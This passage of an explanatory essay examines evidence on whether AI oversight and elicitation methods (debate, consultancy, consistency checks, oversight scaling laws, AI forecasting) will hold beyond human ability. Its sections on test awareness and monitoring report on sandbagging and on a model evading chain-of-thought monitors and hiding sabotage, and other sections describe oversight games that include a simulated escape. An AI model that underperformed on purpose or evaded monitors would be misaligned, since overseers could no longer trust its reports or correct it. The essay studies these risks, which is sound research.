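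Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which that strategy would be of little use. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its first answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its first answer.

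The model's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases. Participants overcame the error in 72 of them, though in 20 of those the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. Participants therefore accepted about 62% of the model's wrong answers, and their overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of its right ones. About 80% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 75% before any checking, which is a small improvement for roughly seven minutes of work per question.

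Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, and their stated probabilities had worse Brier scores. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

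These results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, reviewed 106 experiments and found that when an AI was better than people at a task, people working with it usually did worse than the AI alone. A person who overrules a better-informed system needs a way to tell when it is wrong.

### People who judge debates

Debate is supposed to supply that knowledge. In the 2023 and 2024 studies, it worked best when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue about a text the judge couldn't see, and judges did better than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting, but a more capable consultant made the judge less accurate.

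Part of the benefit in these studies may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the judge see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly. This matters a lot for work beyond human ability, because people can often read the whole output and still not know whether it is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges without any hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known technologies, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded research. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions and balanced them so that about half began with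 a false belief about the general topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate, unlike consultancy, corrected some mistaken beliefs. But guessing would have been right half of the time, and the debate percentages match 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the final debate score has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing.

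Two other findings suggest ways to get more accurate judgments from people. When the researchers pooled the debate and discussion groups and kept only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the judgments qualified. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Even 75% is well below the homeowner's 99% threshold, so assisted judgment this accurate could support only decisions in which a mistake would do little harm.

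### Models as judges

People are too slow to judge every answer during training, so developers would often use a weaker model as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help such judges. Without any prompted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not a statistically significant drop), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

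Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic argue for or against it, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. They tried five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, and measured how well the judge identified both right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic improved this score by between 7 and 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no difference in the other two.

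The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict whether the critic helped. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, which lowered its false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit. The authors caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that all their problems had answers a program could check.

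Given this explanation, forecasters can test in advance whether a critic recognises errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the claims it receives. Both tests need tasks with known answers.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors correlate within juries of identical models, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on one benchmark. At 0.95, seven jurors are worth about 1.04 independent ones, by the formula for correlated test answers given earlier. Juries that mixed models from different developers also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than three, although discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from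 58% to 64%.

Debate may be more useful for training models than for judging finished answers. When an AI supplies the ratings during training, models often learn to earn high ratings without doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues say they provide the first evidence that debate reduces this problem. They cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

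### Persuasion without an opponent

AI debaters trained to win will become more persuasive, and AI systems can already out-argue skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points. AI moved them 4.6 points more, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

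The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05).

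This doesn't show that people would pick the wrong winner in a debate. Each listener heard only one side, on political questions without a correct answer, and reported an opinion instead of trying to establish a fact. That is much closer to consultancy than to debate, where an equally fast and skilful opponent can point out false claims the listener would miss.

The results do count against relying on the judge to notice falsehoods unaided. They also suggest that debate rules matter. If one side makes 37 claims, an opponent with three turns of 100 words can't rebut them all, so a debate without length limits could favour whichever side makes more claims. The persuasive effect fades from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that is little help to a judge who approves a model the same day.

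### A model for forecasting oversight

None of these experiments shows directly what will happen when the gap between judge and system is much wider. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model that makes explicit predictions. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players use. If the Guard's score is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

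*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

With equal scores, the Guard wins half of the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, and its chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9%. This calculation leaves out any advantage from the task itself. An accountant looking for one forged invoice may have an easier job than the forger, who has to make every detail consistent. If the task gives the Guard a 300-point advantage, the deficit shrinks to 100 and the chance rises to 36%.

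A model's skill at a particular game differs from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues link the two with a line in three pieces. Below some level of general ability, the model can't play the game, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until it levels off, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The slope of the rising piece is how much each point of general ability adds to skill at the game, and it can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

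For general ability they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. They then fitted lines for four games, with these results:

- In debate, the Guard is the judge and the Houdinis are the debaters. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This makes sense if a stronger model argues both sides better. On one of the three other question sets, judges barely improved with ability.
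- In a code-inspection game, the Houdini hides a fault in a program. Its score rose faster with general ability than the Guard's did. However, the stronger models mostly produced more faults that worked, and those faults were no harder to detect.
- In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, both sides improved with ability, but the Guards improved faster.
- In a simulated escape from an AI company, the Guards improved and the Houdinis hardly did.

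### A chain of overseers

A developer could divide a large gap into smaller ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. The chain works only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides. If *g* is the total gap in general ability, *a* is the Guard's advantage from the task and *n* is the number of steps, then

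*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10<sup>(*g*/*n* − *a*)/400</sup>]<sup>−*n*</sup>.

For a gap of 400 points this gives:

| Advantage from the task | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

Chaining a few checking steps helps a little if the overseer has an advantage. Otherwise, a chain makes things worse, because each extra step is another chance to fail. The advantage matters far more than the number of steps, which suggests that developers should focus on finding forms of checking that favour the overseer.

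Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines and the best number of steps for each game to estimate the chance of success across a 400-point gap. Their estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code inspection and 9.4% for the simulated escape. A random player almost never wins the other three games, but a debate judge who tosses a coin between two answers wins 50% of the time. The estimate for debate therefore means that the judge gains almost nothing from listening.

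The coin toss also shows a problem with applying the plain Elo formula to debate. At a 400-point deficit, the formula gives the judge a 9% chance. A merely confused judge would do better by guessing, so only a judge misled by the debate would score that low.

### Testing the assumptions

The model places all abilities on one scale, but a system could be much better at persuasion than at spotting errors. The Chatbot Arena score is also based on votes that reward a pleasant style as well as competence. Elasky and colleagues' results support measuring a more specific skill, since the useful predictor was how well the critic and the judge recognised correct solutions. A forecaster could replace the Chatbot Arena score with a direct measure of this skill, but might then need a separate measurement for each kind of work.

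Extrapolation is a more serious weakness. The best model in the study, a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025, had a Chatbot Arena score of 1377 and the weakest had 1103, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the straight lines continue for both sides. The lines would bend outside the measured range if judges stopped improving, or if debaters learned tricks that work only on much weaker judges. Engels and colleagues also left out the possibility that debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, and they only prompted models to behave deceptively, whereas training might produce better deceivers.

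The debate results also come from only 20 questions from each of four sets. For questions about a text, only the debaters could read the text, so, as in the earlier studies, some of the judge's success may have come from learning what it said.

Finally, multiplying the probabilities assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely. As with the rocket's valve settings, errors that tend to occur together can raise the chance that every step succeeds. Four steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed 66% of the time if they are independent, but 90% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

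Dependence can also make the chain much weaker. The first overseer might approve a second that is mostly sound but slightly too lenient, which then approves a third that is more lenient still. If the chances of success at the four steps fall from 90% to 80%, 60% and 40%, the whole chain succeeds only 17% of the time. The experiments couldn't detect this kind of decline, because they tested each step separately and no model trained or approved the next.

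## From tests with known answers to tasks nobody can check

Researchers scored every method described so far on tasks whose answers somebody knew. Anyone who forecasts that one of these methods will also work where nobody knows the answers is relying on an argument like this:

1. The method works on stand-in tasks.
2. The stand-in tasks resemble the target tasks in the ways that matter.
3. The model behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers.
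4. So the method will work on the target tasks.

### Does the method work on stand-in tasks?

Scores on stand-in tasks are often too high because researchers pick the best of many attempts. If they try 20 methods on 100 yes-or-no questions and all 20 are no better than tossing a coin, the best will still get about 59 right on average. On 100 new questions, it will probably get about 50. The questions may also be too convenient, as Canavan and colleagues suspected of earlier studies.

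Researchers can fix most of this. They can settle every detail of a method in advance and run it once on fresh questions, and they can build harder datasets, as Canavan and colleagues did. The score is then an ordinary measurement with a margin of error, which makes this the easiest premise to establish.

### Do the stand-ins resemble the target?

Stand-in tasks always differ from the target task in that somebody knows the answers. If that difference affects whether the method works, adding more stand-ins won't reveal the problem. The human simulator in the eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) problem is the extreme case, because it gives wrong answers only where people would.

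Skill can also fail to carry over between tasks that look similar. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems that did well on ordinary questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election, did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. The test took place about a year before the post, and researchers expect the weakness to fade gradually. Before the test, though, a good record on ordinary questions would have seemed a good reason to trust the conditional forecasts.

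Defenders of the premise can reply that researchers can find out which differences matter. If a method keeps working when researchers change the subject matter, the difficulty and the share of correct answers in the data, one more change is less likely to break it. Researchers can also use sandwiching, which puts the supervisors in roughly the position they would be in on the target task.

That is a good reply, but researchers can only vary the features they think of. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could test the method on real cases, so its weakness might stay hidden until it failed catastrophically.

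### Does the model behave the same way unchecked?

A model with test awareness, meaning that it can recognise when it is being tested, could distort its developer's measurements by behaving differently during tests. For example, it could deliberately do worse on a task than it is able to, which is often called sandbagging.

A model that holds back in tests looks less capable than it is, so forecasters may underestimate how soon its work will be too advanced for people to check. If a model takes more care or answers more honestly in tests than elsewhere, elicitation looks more reliable than it will be in use. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training with automatic checks rewards careful work on problems that resemble graded exercises, and the habit may not extend to other problems.

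Developers look for such behaviour partly by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that this has become harder. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade detection while carrying out certain sabotage tasks.

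The main reply is that a model can be able to evade monitors without being inclined to. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended on the model's chain of thought, part of the drop could come from Astra writing less there.

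Monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Those evaluations include conditions where nobody encouraged the model to evade anything.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, difficult tasks would carry less of this risk because they usually need a lot of reasoning, but that advantage may not last. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its computation without writing anything down. They worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the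 technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

Developers can also hide test questions among real tasks. If the model can't tell which is which, its behaviour on the test questions is a fair sample of its behaviour on the real tasks. How long this will work depends on whether developers improve at disguising tests faster than models improve at spotting them.

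A forecaster can estimate the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold. With hypothetical values of 90%, 70% and 80%, the probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. If a premise is false, the method might still work on the target, but the tests would give no reason to expect that.

### What a passed test adds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a method is reliable once it has passed a test. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 40% of methods like this one are reliable on the target task. A reliable method passes the stand-in test 90% of the time, and an unreliable one passes 60% of the time. Then

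P(reliable | passed) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 50%.

Among 1,000 methods, 400 would be reliable and 600 unreliable. In each group, 360 would pass the test, so passing raises the probability that a method is reliable only from 40% to 50%. Failing is more informative, since 40 reliable methods and 240 unreliable ones would fail, which lowers the probability to 14%.

How informative a pass is depends mainly on how often unreliable methods pass:

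| Share of unreliable methods that pass | Probability that a method that passed is reliable |
|---|---|
| 90% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% |

If all reliable methods passed the test instead of 90%, the probability that a passing method is reliable would rise only from 50% to 53%. Researchers should therefore look for tests that unreliable methods would fail.

Several tests are better than one if unreliable methods pass them for different reasons. Each independent pass multiplies the odds that the method is reliable by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so five passes raise the probability from 40% to 84%. But if whatever got a method through the first test also gets it through the other four, the probability stays at the 50% it reached after the first pass.

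In practice nobody knows the 60% figure. Researchers could estimate it by deliberately building flawed methods and counting how many pass, but this would cover only the flaws they can think of.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The best evidence would come from the target tasks themselves, or from tasks that the supervisors can't tell apart from them, and would rarely look good for an unreliable method. By that standard, six kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows:

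1. Answers sealed from the supervisors. Suppose a mining company asks an AI to judge from surface measurements which of 3,000 sites contain copper. It drills 300 of them, chosen at random, and hides the results from the team that trains and questions the model. The team works as blindly on those 300 as on the rest, so the errors there give a fair estimate of the error rate for all 3,000. Sealed answers can't cover questions that nobody has any way to answer. They also work only once, because a team that adjusts its method after seeing them needs a new set.
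2. Results that somebody formally proves later. These can come from the target tasks, and a machine-checked proof leaves very little doubt, as when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed OpenAI's weaker claim about the zeta function. But people settle some claims sooner than others, and perhaps the easier ones first. If a model makes 100 claims and people later settle 60, of which 57 turn out to be right, the overall share of right claims could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Formal proof is also mostly limited to mathematics and software.
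3. Predictions that come true. These can concern almost any subject, and the supervisors can't know the answers in advance. They take time, and a single outcome reveals little about whether a probability was well judged.
4. Consistency checks. People can run these on the target tasks straight away. They can prove that some of a model's answers are wrong, but they can't prove that any are right.
5. Trends as the capability gap widens. Researchers can measure how a method's error rate changes over the gaps they are able to create. This shows whether things are getting worse, but extending the trend is risky. If the error rate is 2%, 4% and 8% at gaps of 100, 200 and 300 points, a curve that keeps doubling predicts 64% at 600 points. A quadratic curve fits the same three measurements perfectly and predicts 32%.
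6. Failures that people discover afterwards. One such failure proves that a method can go wrong unnoticed, and it shows how long the error stayed hidden. It gives almost no idea of the error rate. If people have found 20 wrong answers among 10,000, the true number is 40 if they catch half of all errors and 2,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

Sealed answers rank first here because checking an AI against a random sample of them gives an error rate, which is needed to forecast reliability. Formal proof would rank above them for anyone who cares about a single result.

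### What consistency checks can catch

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds on the fact that people often know how correct answers must relate to one another without knowing the answers. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. When a model breaks a rule like this, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

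"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. The program scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the score should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.05 in about 20% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% (about 180 positions). A beginner can recognise these mistakes by comparing the scores.

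The number of failures found depends heavily on how hard people look. When the researchers stopped testing random positions and instead evolved positions to make the program contradict itself, they found up to nine times as many failures of a given size. A model that passes a random sample of consistency checks may therefore still make serious errors that a targeted search would expose. Letting the program examine eight times as many possible continuations reduced failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, so the program became more consistent as it got stronger, but slowly.

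Fluri and colleagues also tested language models, including on bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Almost nobody would defend that pattern, though legal experts might disagree about who deserves bail.

#### Consistent and still wrong

A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. A forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance will always satisfy the rule that the two probabilities add up to 100%. A human simulator, meaning a model that answers as a person would, could consistently repeat people's mistaken beliefs.

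Consistency is nevertheless some evidence of accuracy, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a clever gambler could guarantee by betting against the model. For an event with forecast probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the measure is

*V* = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

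If *p* and *q* add up to 1, *V* is zero. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, *V* is about 0.01. If they are 0.01 and 0.89, their sum is also off by 0.1, but *V* is about 0.06, because the same error matters more when a forecast is close to certainty. Among the models tested, the more consistent ones generally had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probability, but other rules gave little indication of accuracy.

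The link between consistency and accuracy weakened when they tried to exploit it. They built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4. Prompting it to consider each question together with its opposite reduced the share of pairs with large contradictions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent.

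More recent work has improved both consistency and accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions. It reduced the contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Most of the gain in accuracy came from letting the small model read the reasoning behind each forecast. The score improved by 9.3% with the reasoning but only 2.7% without it. Removing contradictions did not always improve accuracy, as a language model without the special training removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse.

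A consistency check is most useful as evidence when nobody has trained the model to pass it. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can see whether consistent models were also more accurate over several years.

### Forecasting as a test of elicitation

When an AI forecasts an election, nobody can check the answer until the result is known, usually within months. Forecasting therefore tests how accurate a model's answers are when nobody can yet check them. It also shows how much elicitation matters, because developers often get different results from the same model by changing how they ask.

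#### From past events to future ones

Some early tests avoided the wait by using events that had already happened. Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* reports that a bot got 87.7% of 177 past Metaculus questions right, while the site's human crowd got 87.0%. The developers tried to restrict the bot to information available at the time. One participant in a discussion of the claim, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, offered bets that the bot would do worse on future events and asked how the developers had dealt with contamination, meaning traces of the outcome in the material a model has seen. Future events avoid that problem because their outcomes don't exist yet.

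Metaculus now regularly compares bots with professional forecasters on questions about future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap could be due to chance. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both, an AI won for the first time on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

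A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated the trend in Brier scores to predict parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The trend held up, although AI systems only had to close a gap equal to about one year of progress.

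#### Disputes over the comparison

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that the newer models and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. The human forecasts date from 2024. The Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. Hatch's objection is fair, though he has an interest in the matter because his company, Good Judgment, sells human forecasts.

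*Not So Fast*, from Hatch's company Good Judgment, raises another objection. An AI that bases its forecasts on market prices will follow those prices even when the market overreacts to news. Such an AI could score well as long as the market is right, and a new round of human forecasts would not fix the problem. The head-to-head contests on Metaculus answer the complaint about different questions, although Hatch points out that Metaculus professionals are not the superforecasters his company certifies.

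Even if the results are accurate, they put AI forecasts only about level with those of the best people, so they don't yet show how reliable AI is beyond human ability.

#### The effect of how people ask

Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, a program that guides it through research, subquestions and a final estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold is worth nine months of progress in the underlying model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts the lead of specialised systems at about six months. By these estimates, a forecaster who judged AI's ability by asking a chatbot directly would have underestimated it by about six to nine months of progress.

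Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that having a forecasting system break each question into subquestions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, but others can repeat the test with new questions.

Results also depend on how developers combine forecasts. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, even though the ten best bots nearly matched them.

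#### What waiting for outcomes takes

Bosse and colleagues used AI to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. An expert who carefully rechecked 100 of the outcomes disagreed with four. The system had recorded the wrong outcome for two questions and should have cancelled the other two because the necessary data did not exist.

Testing whether an AI's probabilities are accurate requires many questions because each outcome reveals little about a probability. Suppose an AI gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true chance is 60%. Between about 50 and 70 of them will usually happen, so the AI could appear well calibrated by luck. With 400 events, between about 55% and 65% will usually happen, which is low enough to reveal the AI's overconfidence.

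Sometimes people act on a forecast and prevent the outcome. If an AI warns that a dam will fail and engineers reinforce it, the dam stands and the forecast looks mistaken. Fluri and colleagues point out that predictions which change the outcome also complicate consistency checks.

Waiting for the outcome works much less well for distant events. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI forecasters whether Americans will get half as many colds by 2040. One gave 7%, the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake. Even the outcome will barely distinguish the two AIs. If colds have not halved by 2040, this will favour the lower forecast by a factor of 0.93/0.912, or 1.02.

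The same author also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, which he hopes to see. The AIs put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. He remains hopeful because forecasters have a strong record on questions like elections but a much more limited one on strange or long-range events. This reason is convenient for him, but it may be sound. Accuracy on short-range forecasts is a proxy for accuracy on long-range ones, so trusting an AI's forecasts about 2040 requires the same three premises as before.

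### The rule of three

For outputs that are simply right or wrong, statisticians have a quick way to work out how many checks a claim of high reliability needs. If a method errs with probability *ε* on each answer, the chance of *n* faultless answers in a row is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ 3/*ε*.

By the rule of three, it takes about 300 checks without a fault to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That is why 300 faultless pages were enough for the court's translators to reach that conclusion. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 checks, and a limit of one in a million takes three million. If one check finds a fault, the 1% limit takes about 470 checks instead of 300.

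Three hundred answers about wiring, all correct, would be just enough for the homeowner whose reliance threshold was 99%. Whether anyone has time to check that many answers depends on the task. The expert who rechecked outcomes for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question, so 300 would take 65 hours. A referee who spent 150 hours on each proof would need 45,000 hours to check 300, or about 24 years of full-time work.

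The rule also assumes that the check catches every error. In the experiment where people discussed a model's answers with it, they accepted about 62% of the wrong answers and so caught only about 38%. A checker with that detection rate would need about 790 answers with no detected errors to support the same claim.

Correlated errors are a bigger obstacle. By the earlier formula, answers whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* provide no more evidence than 1/*ρ* independent answers, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten, and ten faultless checks only support a claim that the error rate is below about 26%. To support a stronger claim, the developer would have to test the method on questions where its errors are less likely to share a cause.

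## Writing forecasting questions that can be settled

Some questions are easy to resolve but don't measure what people want to know. In January 2022 forecasters gave Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022) a 31% chance of resolving Yes. It resolved No within two months. But the Alignment Research Center had split its prize money into many smaller awards for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), so the outcome was weak evidence of how much progress the contestants had made.

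"Will AI models tell people the truth in 2030?" has the opposite problem, because it is about the right thing but nobody could resolve it. Most published questions on verification and elicitation fall between these extremes.

### Arb Research's list

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to write *AI safety forecasting questions*. The list rates each question's importance from one to three stars and marks some three-star questions as suitable for a forecasting tournament or possibly unresolvable. Arb says the boundary between these two groups is fairly arbitrary. When no other source could settle a question, Arb often proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate.

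Four of the questions bear directly on elicitation and oversight:

| Question | Possible deadlines | Stars | Basis for resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will somebody propose a reporter that always states what the vault's AI believes about the diamond? | 2024 to 2034 | 1 | The ELK report's authors think the proposal over 90% likely to work |
| Will an AI trained through human-judged debate score 100% on TruthfulQA? | 2026 to 2038 | 1 | The test score |
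| Will an interpretability method, which examines a model's internal computation, predict that a large AI will misbehave? | 2025 to 2050 | 3 | The council's judgment |
| Will at least 85% of alignment researchers consider alignment solved? | 2028 to 2042 | 3 | The council's estimate, probably guided by surveys |

The ELK question depends on the opinion of Christiano and colleagues, who know the problem as well as anyone. Arb doesn't specify what happens if they disagree with one another or never read the proposal. They could also be confident in a proposal that doesn't work. If they had been 90% confident in one of the prizewinning ideas before the Center found a counterexample to it, the question would have resolved Yes for a flawed method.

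A perfect score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, is a strange target. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each question right would have only a 44% chance of getting them all right. If the answer key contained a single mistake, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

A perfect score would also be weak evidence that debate helps, because a developer could add a few hours of debate training to a model that would have scored 100% without it. TruthfulQA is only a stand-in task, so even a real benefit from debate might not carry over to the tasks it stands in for. Arb separately asks when any AI will score 100%. If debate-trained models reached that score no sooner than others, debate probably didn't help.

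The interpretability question is about something more useful, but its wording is loose. The headline suggests that one successful prediction would be enough, while the details require a method that can predict misbehaviour "systematically". Arb sets no limit on false alarms, so a method that predicted misbehaviour from every model would be right about every model that misbehaved. A stricter version could use 20 models, ten of them secretly trained by their developers to misbehave, and require the method to classify at least 18 correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve that about once in 5,000 attempts.

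A poll of alignment researchers is easier to carry out, but the result would depend on who counts as one. People who think the problem is solved may leave the field, so current researchers would be less optimistic than the full group of people who have ever worked on it. A more serious difficulty is that a misaligned model capable of misleading its overseers might also convince researchers that it was aligned, and its deception could then cause the question to resolve Yes.

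In another version, Arb asks what share of alignment researchers will consider the problem solved once AI companies' revenue reaches 0.2%, 2% or 20% of American GDP. According to a note, the combined revenue of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia is about 3% of GDP. If all of that revenue counts, it had passed the two lower thresholds before Arb published the question.

The list's closest question to how hard checking is has three stars and is about what share of all working hours people will spend overseeing AI models. That share would rise if each output took longer to check, but also if companies used ten times as much AI. It would fall if better tools made checking quick or if people gave up on checking. To measure how hard checking is, a forecaster would need both the hours spent checking each output and the error rate.

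### Two markets on ELK

Manifold is a website where anyone can post a question and decide how it resolves. Traders bet on the outcome, usually with play money, and the price serves as a probability.

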